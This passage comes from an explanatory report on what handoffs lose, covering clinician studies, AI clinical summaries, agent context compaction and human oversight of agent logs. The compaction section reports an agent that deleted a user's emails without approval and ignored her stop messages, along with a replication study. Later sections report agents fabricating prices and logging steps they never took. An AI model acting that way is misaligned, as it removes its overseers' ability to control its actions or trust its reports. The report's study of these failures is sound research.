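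The same sessions therefore yielded either 28 omissions or a loss of nearly half the essential information, depending on how the researchers defined an omission. In the error analysis they counted mistakes, while in the later analysis they compared each handoff with an ideal that another group of experts might have drawn up differently. Different studies also define omissions differently, so their omission rates are not comparable. This applies to the 12% for nurses' shift reports, the 45% in Cleveland and the 67% of background cues that never reached a doctor in Houston.

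Nearly all the Geneva handoffs began with the patient's history, and about half ended with how ill the patient was. A receiver who is losing concentration by then may miss how ill the patient is, which should decide whom to see first. In 54% of the handoffs, the doctor mentioned no complication that might arise overnight.

A handoff can also leave out whole patients. One participant presented only three of the six patients. Doctors choose which patients to report as well as which facts, and *Physician handoffs* (Blondon, Wipfli and colleagues, 2015) explored this choice in group discussions with junior and senior doctors.

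### Senders who believe that the message arrived

*Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (Chang, Arora and colleagues, 2010) tested whether interns, first-year doctors at a children's hospital in Chicago, knew how much their handoffs left out. Doctors who knew this could repeat the important parts or ask what the other person had understood. After a night shift, each outgoing intern predicted what the incoming intern would name as the most important information about each patient, and why. The researchers then asked the incoming intern.

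For 60% of the patients, the outgoing intern wrongly believed they had communicated what they considered the most important piece of information. The outgoing and incoming interns also disagreed about the reasons behind 60% of the items. Yet both rated the quality of the handoffs highly.

The 60% may include cases where the outgoing intern mentioned the key fact clearly and the incoming intern heard it but thought something else was more important, so it is not an omission rate. For an overseer, the result can be much the same as an omission, because a fact that nobody recognises as important is unlikely to affect the decision. The study was small, with 72 patients, and the researchers interviewed interns on only 59% of possible occasions.

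The handoff conditions were better than in many hospitals. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), the interns spent 10 to 15 minutes on handoffs in a dedicated room, with more experienced doctors supervising. The interns could also consult their written handoff notes during the interviews, so poor memory alone doesn't explain the results.

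The incoming intern recognised 65% of tasks and 69% of advice about what to do if something happened, but only 38% of facts about the patient. A doctor can turn a fact, such as a low sodium level, into a task and a piece of advice by saying "Repeat the sodium at midnight, and call the senior doctor if it is below 120." The Geneva doctors often left out this kind of advice.

High ratings from the receivers can mislead anyone who judges handoffs by staff satisfaction, because an incoming doctor may be quite content with an account that leaves out the decisive fact.

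### Why people leave facts out

These studies measured what people omitted much more thoroughly than why. The best-supported explanation is that people select facts according to the immediate reason for the conversation. A nurse who phones because a patient is confused will describe the confusion but may leave out the sodium result, which can seem like a detail of the patient's history. The difference between the two kinds of cue in Houston fits this explanation, as does the finding in Chicago that tasks were communicated more successfully than knowledge. But neither study observed the speakers' reasoning, so this explanation is inferred from these results.

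A rival explanation is that the person never recognised the fact. *Safety issues may be missed in EHR reviews* describes a simulation by Sakata and colleagues in which 74 doctors, nurses and pharmacists read an electronic chart containing 14 safety items. All three professions were poor at spotting them. In Houston, the nurse may likewise have missed some of the lost information while reading, before she phoned. She would need help with the chart if she had overlooked the sodium, but a reason to mention it if she had seen it.

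Another explanation is that speakers assume the listener already knows what they know. After a night with a patient, an intern may find it obvious that "watch her breathing" refers to the asthma attack at three in the morning. Arora, one of the Chicago researchers, said in *Problems with handoffs* (Today's Hospitalist) that people use vague language and assume that others know what they mean. The study measured the overconfidence that this explanation predicts, but the interns' interviews did not separately test the explanation itself, which comes from psychological research on conversation.

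Differences between the professions can't fully explain the information lost between nurses and doctors, because doctors also omit a lot when they speak to other doctors. Differences in training are still a popular explanation for communication problems between the two groups. *Handoffs* describes nurses as giving a broad narrative and doctors as wanting a few critical points, but it does not measure how much information is lost as a result. The Houston study can't measure this either, because all its senders were nurses and all its receivers were doctors.

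Senior doctors don't seem to leave out less than junior ones. Maughan and colleagues found no significant difference in omissions between the two groups. In Geneva, supervisors' handoffs were no more complete than residents', although the supervisors had an average of 6.5 more years of experience. Only 2 of the 30 doctors there had any training in handoffs. Experience may do little by itself because senders seldom find out what the other person missed, but none of the studies tested this.

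Rank could still affect what people are willing to ask or report. *Handoffs* mentions a study in which new nurses who needed information went to colleagues who seemed less authoritarian. This is only indirect evidence about what a nurse leaves out when phoning a senior doctor at night, because it concerns whom people approach with questions.

None of the studies here measured whether people are reluctant to pass on bad news, and the Houston results give little reason to think reluctance was the main problem. In 90% of calls there, the sender conveyed that something was wrong. The missing information was usually a laboratory value or a drug, which reflected badly on no one. Reluctance might matter more when the sender has made a mistake, or when the news would force a superior to change a plan.

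Interruption is the only common explanation that researchers tested directly, and they found little support for it. Interruptions are frequent in hospitals. *Handoffs* cites a study in which they affected 31% of exchanges between clinicians, or about 11 an hour. But in Cleveland the number of interruptions was not significantly associated with omissions of examination findings or laboratory results, and the Yale researchers found no apparent link between interruptions and the omission of low blood pressure or oxygen. The Houston nurses prepared without distractions and still failed to volunteer the background cue in 67 of 93 calls.

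## What AI-written summaries leave out or change

Hospitals have begun using software to write some of the accounts that nurses and doctors used to write. Language models left out less information than clinicians in some comparisons and more in others, even though a model can process a long chart in seconds without being interrupted.

### From the chart to the summary

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It bases each token on its instructions, the notes supplied to it and what it has written so far. Its *context window* is the most text it can work from at once. A fact outside the window can get into the summary only as a guess.

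An AI summary can leave out facts because the notes containing them did not fit in the model's context window. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, studied a tool at UC San Diego that summarises a patient's earlier notes. Its window held 8,192 tokens for the notes and the summary together, and one doctor complained that this left room for only two notes. Newer tools have far more space. The tool described in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, tested at a Dutch hospital in 2025, had room for 128,000 tokens.

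Even when a model can read a lot of text at once, someone has to decide which notes to give it. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, a study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the model chose by title from at most seven notes. These were the latest notes of each type from the patient's last hospital stay, so the model could not use a heart scan from the stay before that.

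The model then has to select what matters, often with little guidance. *VeriFact* (2025) prints the prompts for a system that cuts a patient's notes into chunks and has a model summarise each chunk in one to four sentences. The model then merges these summaries into at most four sentences, so what looks to the reader like a single step is a short chain of summaries. Both prompts call for "the key points" without defining them. Suppose a slightly raised potassium appears in one chunk and a new drug that raises potassium appears in another. Each looks minor by itself, and the model may drop the potassium before it processes the two facts together.

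Paraphrasing can change the facts that a summary keeps. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose doctors had switched them from one blood thinner, fondaparinux, to another, apixaban. The summary said the patient had started apixaban. The next doctor would not learn that the patient had already been taking a blood thinner, or ask whether the first one had failed.

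Models also misplace events in time. In the UCSF emergency study, the model given an early version of the prompt reported past events as part of the current visit, and the researchers had to add worked examples. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, traced most of the low correctness ratings to wrong dates.

A summary can easily lose uncertainty, because a firm statement is usually shorter than a hedged one. A note might say "probably pneumonia, but heart failure not ruled out, treating both", and a summary might shorten this to "treated for pneumonia", which leaves out the reason to check the heart again. A model can also add a reason that nobody recorded. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the diabetes was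 getting worse. According to the record, the doctor raised the dose because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and the blood test that would show whether the diabetes was worse had not yet been done.

### The Stanford pilot

The most informative test in routine care is a pilot at Stanford Health Care, published in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. Every night for ten weeks in 2025, a tool called MedAgentBrief drafted a summary of each patient's stay on a 24-bed ward. The ward's 11 doctors could use, edit or ignore the drafts.

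In the tool Grolleau and colleagues describe, the model writes a first draft from the admission note and the latest progress note. It then goes through the other progress notes in date order, adds what seems important from each and tags every new statement with the note it came from. Finally, it looks for statements that the notes don't support. The pilot used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

During the pilot, the ward discharged 384 patients, and the doctors used AI text in 219 of the final summaries (57%). They gave feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. Omissions may have been much more common than hallucinations partly because the tool's last pass checks statements already in the draft.

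epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) lists several reasons for the missing items. Some events happened after the overnight draft. Some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the clinical notes, where the tool did not look. In other cases the model had the detail and did not treat it as important. A better model would help only with the last of these.

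TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the paper on what the doctors said was missing: plans for stable long-term conditions, doubt about the diagnosis, and details that the summary had included but not emphasised enough. Details of the last kind are not strictly omissions by the definition used in earlier sections, so the figure of 25 may be slightly too high.

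The doctors rated 88 of the 100 unedited summaries as having no potential for harm, 9 as unlikely to cause mild harm, 2 as likely or extremely likely to cause mild harm, and 1 as likely to cause moderate harm. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes the last case. The summary correctly included the patient's move from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but it omitted that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral antibiotics were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader could easily have thought the oral antibiotics were the rest of the treatment. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk.

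One doctor in the pilot credited a draft with highlighting a patient's anaemia, which had little to do with the hospital stay but which the patient's regular doctor needed to know about. She said the drafts helped most with complicated patients she had met shortly before they went home.

These figures could be too favourable. The doctors gave feedback on 88 of the 219 summaries they used but on only 12 of the 165 they did not use. If they tended to discard the worst drafts, the results include very few of those drafts. The pilot also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the doctors would have left out less if they had written the summaries themselves.

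### Comparisons with clinicians

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compares AI-written summaries with physicians' summaries in a blinded UCSF study of 100 hospital stays, each lasting three to six days. Two reviewers read each summary. The AI summaries contained an average of 2.91 errors and the physicians' summaries 1.82. Reviewers also found the AI summaries less comprehensive (3.72 against 4.13 out of 5), but more concise and more coherent. They rated overall quality about the same and had no clear preference.

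Errors in the AI summaries were no more harmful on average than errors in the physicians' summaries, but there were more of them. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, where 4 means potential for permanent harm, whole AI summaries averaged 0.84 and whole physicians' summaries 0.36. One AI summary reached 4, and none of the physicians' summaries did. The researchers ran the analysis in July 2024, so the model they tested is at least two years old.

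Other studies have favoured the AI. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, GPT-4 and primary care doctors each wrote summaries of about 100 words for 70 simulated records. The raters thought GPT-4 was less likely to omit important information, and they noted about as many inaccuracies in its summaries (11) as in the doctors' (12). But they agreed that a summary was free of superfluous information in only 40.5% of ratings for GPT-4, compared with 91.9% for the doctors. A model that includes more will omit less, but it will also include more details like the loose stools in Houston, which drew doctors towards the wrong diagnosis. Each record covered only ten consultations, so the model didn't have to search a long chart. The raters also guessed the author correctly about 90% of the time, so the blinding was rather weak.

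The clearest evidence in favour of AI summaries comes from the UCSF emergency study. Emergency doctors often write a one-sentence summary of a patient's history and reason for coming in. Twenty-one of them compared such sentences from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with those physicians had written for the same 99 visits. The preprint, *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, reports higher average ratings for the AI on completeness (3.69 against 3.25 out of 5) and accuracy (4.18 against 3.40). The reviewers preferred the AI's sentence in about half of the cases and the physician's in 38%. The physicians had written theirs during ordinary work in a busy department, so the comparison is fair for judging what the next reader will actually get.

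In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) had physicians at New York University edit AI-written and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital admissions. The physicians changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physician text. The AI summaries were at least as complete but contained more fabrications. The research team included at least one employee of Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems.

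The results don't neatly fit a pattern of AI doing well on short tasks and badly on long ones. Studies at UCSF and New York University both looked at summaries of whole hospital stays but reached different results on completeness. AI also did worse than humans on some short tasks. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, from 2024, physicians' notes scored higher than AI-generated ones for completeness (4.16 against 4.00 out of 5) and, by a wider margin, for correctness (4.90 against 4.52). In *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions*, GPT-4o's histories of 20 children with orthopaedic problems fell furthest short of those by humans in describing the accident and keeping track of where in the body the problem was. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge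 Reports* warns that earlier findings of AI outperforming experts came from particular summarising tasks and may not carry over to discharge reports.

### A heart valve that changed severity

The UC San Diego tool summarises earlier notes to give doctors background on a patient. In 2024, ten physicians tried it on recent patients' records and commented on 147 of its summaries. Kahl and colleagues classified the comments and counted 71 favourable remarks, 46 about missing information, 20 about confusing information and 5 about hallucinations or errors. One summary left out a patient's ongoing assessment for a kidney transplant, which was recorded in one of the notes it covered.

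One of the five errors was the wrong severity for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. According to the physician's comment, the narrowing was severe in the heart clinic's note but moderate in the summary. Kahl and colleagues' discussion reports the reverse, with "severe" in the summary in place of "moderate". Severe narrowing can call for a new valve, so understating it could delay an operation, while overstating the severity could lead to unnecessary tests.

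The tool ran on the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. The model's small context window caused some of the omissions, and current models have windows many times larger. Another cause, which could easily persist, was that every department used the same prompt, although an emergency doctor and a family doctor need different facts about the same patient.

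### Scribes that listen to the consultation

An AI *scribe* records a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note from it, so the draft can't include facts that nobody says aloud. If a doctor notices a tremor, they have to mention it during the conversation or add it later for it to be in the note.

HealthDay (2026) reports a comparison by Reddy and colleagues in the US veterans' health system. Eleven AI scribes and 18 human note-takers wrote notes from the same recordings of five staged primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, with the widest gap for a patient with acute back pain, where humans averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3. Overall, the AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, by 1.23 points out of 5.

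The difference is large, and these products were made for the task. But the study covered only five cases, and the average for 11 tools may hide some good ones. The human note-takers also worked from recordings, whereas doctors in a clinic have to write notes while seeing other patients. The AI notes were worse than the human notes in the study, but those human notes may be quite a bit better than the ones doctors usually write.

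Doctors who use AI scribes tend to be more positive. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, 20 of 22 physicians agreed that one such tool could produce more complete notes than their current practice. The number who received the survey is unknown, and those who disliked the tool may not have answered. The review article *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models wrote better notes than human scribes.

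### Why the error rates differ

Published omission rates for AI summaries range from a few per cent to more than half. The table shows the different ways researchers have measured them.

| Study | What the AI wrote | Model | How omissions were judged | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford pilot (epocrates) | Summary of a hospital stay | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Doctors on the ward gave feedback | 25 of 100 summaries |
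| Grolleau and colleagues | Summary of a hospital stay | GPT-4o | AI models looked for three key facts per patient | 35% of key facts with MedAgentBrief, 52% with a single prompt |
| Kahl and colleagues | Summary of earlier notes | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Doctors wrote free comments | 46 comments on 147 summaries |
| Williams and colleagues | Summary of an emergency visit | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Two junior doctors compared it with the note | 47 of 100 summaries |
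| *A pilot feasibility study* | Summary of an intensive care stay | GPT-4 | Specialists looked for listed events | 58.5% of events |

The first two rows concern the same tool with different models. Grolleau and colleagues had senior doctors pick three facts that each of 30 patients' summaries must contain. With GPT-4o, the tool included 65% of these facts. If it included each fact independently, only about 27% of summaries would contain all three (0.65³), so nearly three-quarters would omit at least one. In the pilot, one-quarter of summaries had an omission. The pilot's use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, probably accounts for part of the gap, but checking for specific facts also catches omissions that a busy reader would miss.

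An error rate can look small because of the unit used to measure it. Kahl and colleagues cite a study of 450 clinical notes with a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Rates that low probably refer to sentences, not whole notes. If 1.47% of sentences contained a hallucination and these were spread at random, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one.

People also omit a lot when they are scored against a list of required facts. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, from 2024, GPT-4 captured 41.5% of the important events in six intensive care stays, but the doctors in Geneva passed on only 52% of what their senior colleagues had listed. A list can also have gaps. In the study by Grolleau and colleagues, doctors chose the key facts from the physician's own discharge summary, so a fact the physician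 had forgotten did not affect the AI's score, whether the AI included it or left it out.

The number of hallucinations a study finds can depend heavily on how the study is set up. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise notes on 100 emergency visits at UCSF and found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries. Some details in the notes had been blanked out to protect patients' privacy, and GPT-4 sometimes filled them in. This accounted for 15 of the 48 hallucinations that the researchers sorted by type, including the most dangerous one, in which GPT-4 diagnosed a migraine patient with vertigo probably caused by a stroke. A hospital using complete notes wouldn't have that problem. Another 11 of the hallucinations were appointments with specialists that nobody had arranged, which could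 happen at any hospital.

Studies also name the errors differently. Williams and colleagues called a false statement an inaccuracy if the note contained the correct value and a hallucination if it didn't, which is close to the distinction between distortion and fabrication. Kahl and colleagues counted the wrong heart valve severity as a hallucination, but it would be an inaccuracy under Williams and colleagues' rule.

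Newer models may improve more on some types of error than on others. Williams and colleagues also tested GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the share of summaries with an inaccuracy fell from 36% to 10% and the share with a hallucination from 64% to 42%, but the share with an omission only fell from 50% to 47%. GPT-4's summaries were about two-thirds as long, though, so it included slightly more of what mattered in fewer words. Both models are long out of date, and their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. But in the Stanford pilot, which used a much newer model, omissions were still the most common error, followed closely by inaccuracies, while hallucinations were rare. This is consistent with models learning to avoid inventing things faster than they learn to judge what a particular reader needs.

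### When an agent summarises its own work

AI agents also write summaries for their own later use. A long task can fill the context window with instructions, files and the results of earlier actions. In *context compaction*, the program running the agent prompts the model to summarise the work so far and deletes most of the history. The agent then continues from the summary. Compaction usually starts when the window is 90 to 95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.

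The prompt in *RECAP* (2026) calls for a concise summary of progress, key decisions, constraints, next steps and any critical data, much like guidance for a nursing handoff. *RECAP* keeps the original task prompt alongside the summary, but not every program does. An instruction that the user gives halfway through may survive only if the summary repeats it. After several compactions, each new summary is based partly on the previous one. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, warns users that repeated compaction can make it less accurate.

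In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to review her inbox and suggest what to delete or archive, but to do nothing until she approved, according to her account in Willison (2026). This had worked in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which earlier context is replaced with a summary, and her instruction was lost. The agent began deleting emails and ignored several messages from her phone telling it to stop, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it. She calls the episode a "rookie mistake" in Goldman (2026), *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*.

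The explanation that the agent lost an instruction is Yue's own, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), and nobody appears to have published the agent's full log. Yue had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, but she thought she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored the messages she sent afterwards.

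Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation in *Lost in Context Compaction* by recreating the situation. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but to wait for approval before deleting any. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction to wait in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The loss of the instruction therefore explains most of the deletions, though an agent that still has the instruction may disobey it.

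Unlike in a nurse's phone call, the information here comes from the overseer, and the missing fact is the overseer's own order. Yue had good reason to believe the order was still in force.

Wang and colleagues then placed similar instructions in long conversations and records of agents' work. The summaries kept 17% of them on average, but results varied widely. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the material. Some of the test conversations were many unrelated chats joined together, so a summarising model could reasonably have treated an instruction from the first chat as finished. This can't fully explain the losses, because the summaries also kept at most 28.6% of the instructions already present in real programming tasks.

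Stronger models lose instructions too. Salle and colleagues gave recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI long programming tasks, including one type in which the agent had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: it could not copy the original, use the internet or submit work derived from it. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. If each summary had lost a third of the remaining rules, almost none would have been left by then. As with the nurses who took notes, the largest loss came at the first step, and a rule that survived it had a good chance of lasting.

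The agents' scores gave little sign of this. GPT-5.4 scored about as well in runs where it compacted at least 15 times as in runs where it compacted at most about twice. Salle and colleagues argue that an agent can reread its files to recover what it has built, but cannot recover a lost rule that appeared only in the conversation. In records of real users working with agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. Someone who judged the agent by its finished program could therefore miss that it had stopped working under the user's rules.

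The Houston nurses and the Chicago interns showed a similar bias, passing on what needed attention more reliably than the background to it. An agent likewise writes its summary to help finish the task, and an instruction such as "don't delete anything yet" doesn't help with that. Wang and colleagues tested a separate program that collects such instructions and adds them to the context after each compaction. It kept more than 90% of them in all three of their test settings, without changing the model that wrote the summaries.

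## How overseers decide from a relayed account

A doctor who reads a summary that doesn't mention the patient's sodium still has to judge how likely it is to be dangerously low. The right judgment depends on what the person or system that wrote the summary usually leaves out.

### What silence is worth

Suppose a nurse phones a doctor about a confused patient, and 30% of such patients have a critical finding in their charts, such as a very low sodium level. When there is one, the nurse volunteers it 28% of the time, the rate for background cues in the Houston simulation. She never reports a finding that isn't there.

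In 1,000 such calls, 300 patients have the sodium finding, and the nurse tells the doctor about it in 84 of those calls. The nurse doesn't mention it in the other 916 calls, but 216 of those patients have it. So a doctor who hears nothing about the sodium should put the probability of the finding at 216/916, or about 24%, which is only six percentage points below the 30% rate across all the calls.

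If p is the probability beforehand and r is how often the relay mentions the finding when it is present, then

P(present | not mentioned) = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

A doctor who takes "not mentioned" to mean "absent" treats that 24% chance as zero, and would miss 216 of the 300 patients with the finding. For something as dangerous as very low sodium, a one-in-four chance easily justifies a ten-second question.

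The same silence can be much stronger evidence when it comes from a different relay or concerns a different kind of fact. In the table, the prior probability is always 30%.

| How often the relay mentions the finding when it is present | Example | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | A summarising tool that never reads the laboratory system | 30% |
| 28% | Houston nurses, cause of the problem | 24% |
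| 86% | Houston nurses, the problem itself | 6% |
| 99% | Doctors handing over with a printed sheet | 0.4% |

The second and third rows describe the same nurses in the same calls. A doctor who knew only how much these nurses left out on average would therefore infer too little when they didn't mention one thing and too much when they didn't mention the other. The first row resembles the Stanford pilot, where some laboratory results were stored outside the notes that the tool read. If a summary doesn't mention such a result, the reader learns nothing about the result from its absence.

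In practice an overseer rarely knows either number. The reporting rate also varies with the finding. For example, a nurse is probably more likely to mention a sodium of 108 than one of 128. Overseers have few chances to learn a relay's habits from experience, because they often never learn what an account omitted.

Asking about a missing finding helps, though the doctors in Houston seldom asked. The nurses there correctly answered five of eight such questions. If a nurse who is asked reveals the finding five times in eight and otherwise denies it, a "no" would lower the 24% to about 10%. Eight questions are far too few to make that figure reliable, but a direct answer should clearly carry more weight than silence.

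### Believing the log

Overseers also have to decide how far to trust what an account does include. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper based on earlier research, describes two relevant biases. One is automation bias, the over-reliance on machines that Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses. The other is anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

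Automation bias is easiest to recognise when the overseer could have checked the source and didn't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The agent produces a running log of its steps, with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents.

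In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could watch, correct or take over from it. They and the agent together got a pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, a list of tuna appetisers wrong in 5 of 10, and a comparison of aquarium ticket prices wrong in 10 of 12. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed a log entry saying that the agent had added three items to the cart, although the cart in the browser held only two.

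The most common error in the aquarium task was a fabrication. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

These participants were doing three tasks at once, and no comparison group worked without the log. The study therefore shows that people accept a wrong log that they could have checked, but not how many of the errors the log caused.

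### A better display and more confidence

The participants had complained that the log was long and repetitive, so the researchers designed shorter accounts of the agent's work by hand. In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's answer on a finished task was right. They had the full log and one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, or a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed.

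Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Several participants wrote that they accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked logical, or because they would have done much the same themselves. But an agent can follow a sensible plan, visit the right website and still misread a price.

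For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the log and linked each item to the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the plain log. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 (77%) with the new display and 35 (73%) with the plain log. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers in both cases, so the whole improvement came from two right answers that participants had rejected with the plain log. The new display did make checking faster, with participants taking an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject an answer, compared with 271 with the plain log.

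The new display also changed how confident people were in the answers they accepted. On a scale from 1 to 7, average confidence in wrongly accepted answers rose from 3.64 with the plain log to 4.82 with the new display, while confidence in rightly accepted answers fell from 5.05 to 4.71. People using the plain log tended to be less sure when they were wrong, and that doubt might have made them look again. They were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones when they used the new display.

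There were only eleven judgements per group, and the range of plausible values for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. But it is easy to see how such a display could mislead. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own log, so any requirement wrongly logged as met got a green tick. An overseer could take that tick for an independent check when it was based only on the agent's claim.

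### Running checks that can't reveal the error

People might do better if they tested the work itself. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming. Each used an AI agent to write six short programs. Two were correct, two contained an error that made the supplied tests fail, and two contained a *silent defect*, meaning the program broke one of the task's requirements but still passed the tests.

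Participants could read the program, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They knew that the supplied tests covered only basic functions, but not that half of the programs that passed at first were defective. The study used equal numbers of correct and silently defective programs.

One program was meant to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the error at once, because the balance should have been zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

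Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. The 43 failures were seldom due to a lack of checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participant went beyond running the required tests, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its work. Participants in only 35 tasks obtained evidence that could reveal the defect. In five of those they misread the evidence, and in four more they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

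Thirty-four of the 43 failures happened because the participant never obtained the evidence that mattered. The calculation about silence applies here too. Passing a test that never involves a refund provides no evidence about refunds, however many times someone runs it.

Participants had little sense that they had missed anything. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.12 when they missed it and 4.30 when they fixed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed somewhat more, averaging 3.49 when they missed it and 4.14 when they fixed it. They also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of that time presumably went on fixing it.

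Feedback may help overseers fix silent defects. After three tasks, participants learned which of their programs had really worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often. Some of the gain could be due to practice, since the second round had the same format.

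A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a program that failed its tests, but in 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best.

The overall success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed one defect in 8% of attempts and another in 75%. Skill also mattered. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference.

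### What developers say they do

Professional programmers say they rely on much the same signs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Most of the developers used agents every day, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and did most of their oversight before it started or after it finished.

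Many overseers prepared carefully by writing standing instructions, listing actions the agent must never take, agreeing a plan with it and splitting large jobs into small ones. This preparation is also a form of oversight, and it reduces what an overseer has to find out later from the agent's account.

When reviewing finished work, several overseers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. Others took passing tests as proof that the program was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. One compared the work of two agents given the same instructions and felt more confident when they agreed. That is reasonable if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but if the instructions leave out a requirement, both will probably miss it.

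Some overseers trusted the agent most on work they were least able to judge. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

Another developer instead read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues' decisions depended on knowing exactly what the program did. A single developer might also check a prototype much less closely than a product, which makes sense when little depends on the prototype. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as a necessary way to cope with more material than anyone can review. Interviews can't show how many errors get through as a result, but passing tests and a sensible plan are the same signs that misled people in the two sets of experiments.

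When doctors review AI-written text, their edits leave a more visible trace of their oversight. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, published between 2023 and 2025. In trials in real clinics, doctors used few of the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing. Editing shows that someone has read a draft, but a doctor can shorten it and improve its tone without noticing that a fact is wrong or missing.

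### Doctors who decide from an AI's interview

A Google study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), measured whether such edits improve decisions, as part of a larger test of an information chain. An AI system interviewed each patient by text message, and an experienced doctor who never met the patient then decided what to do.

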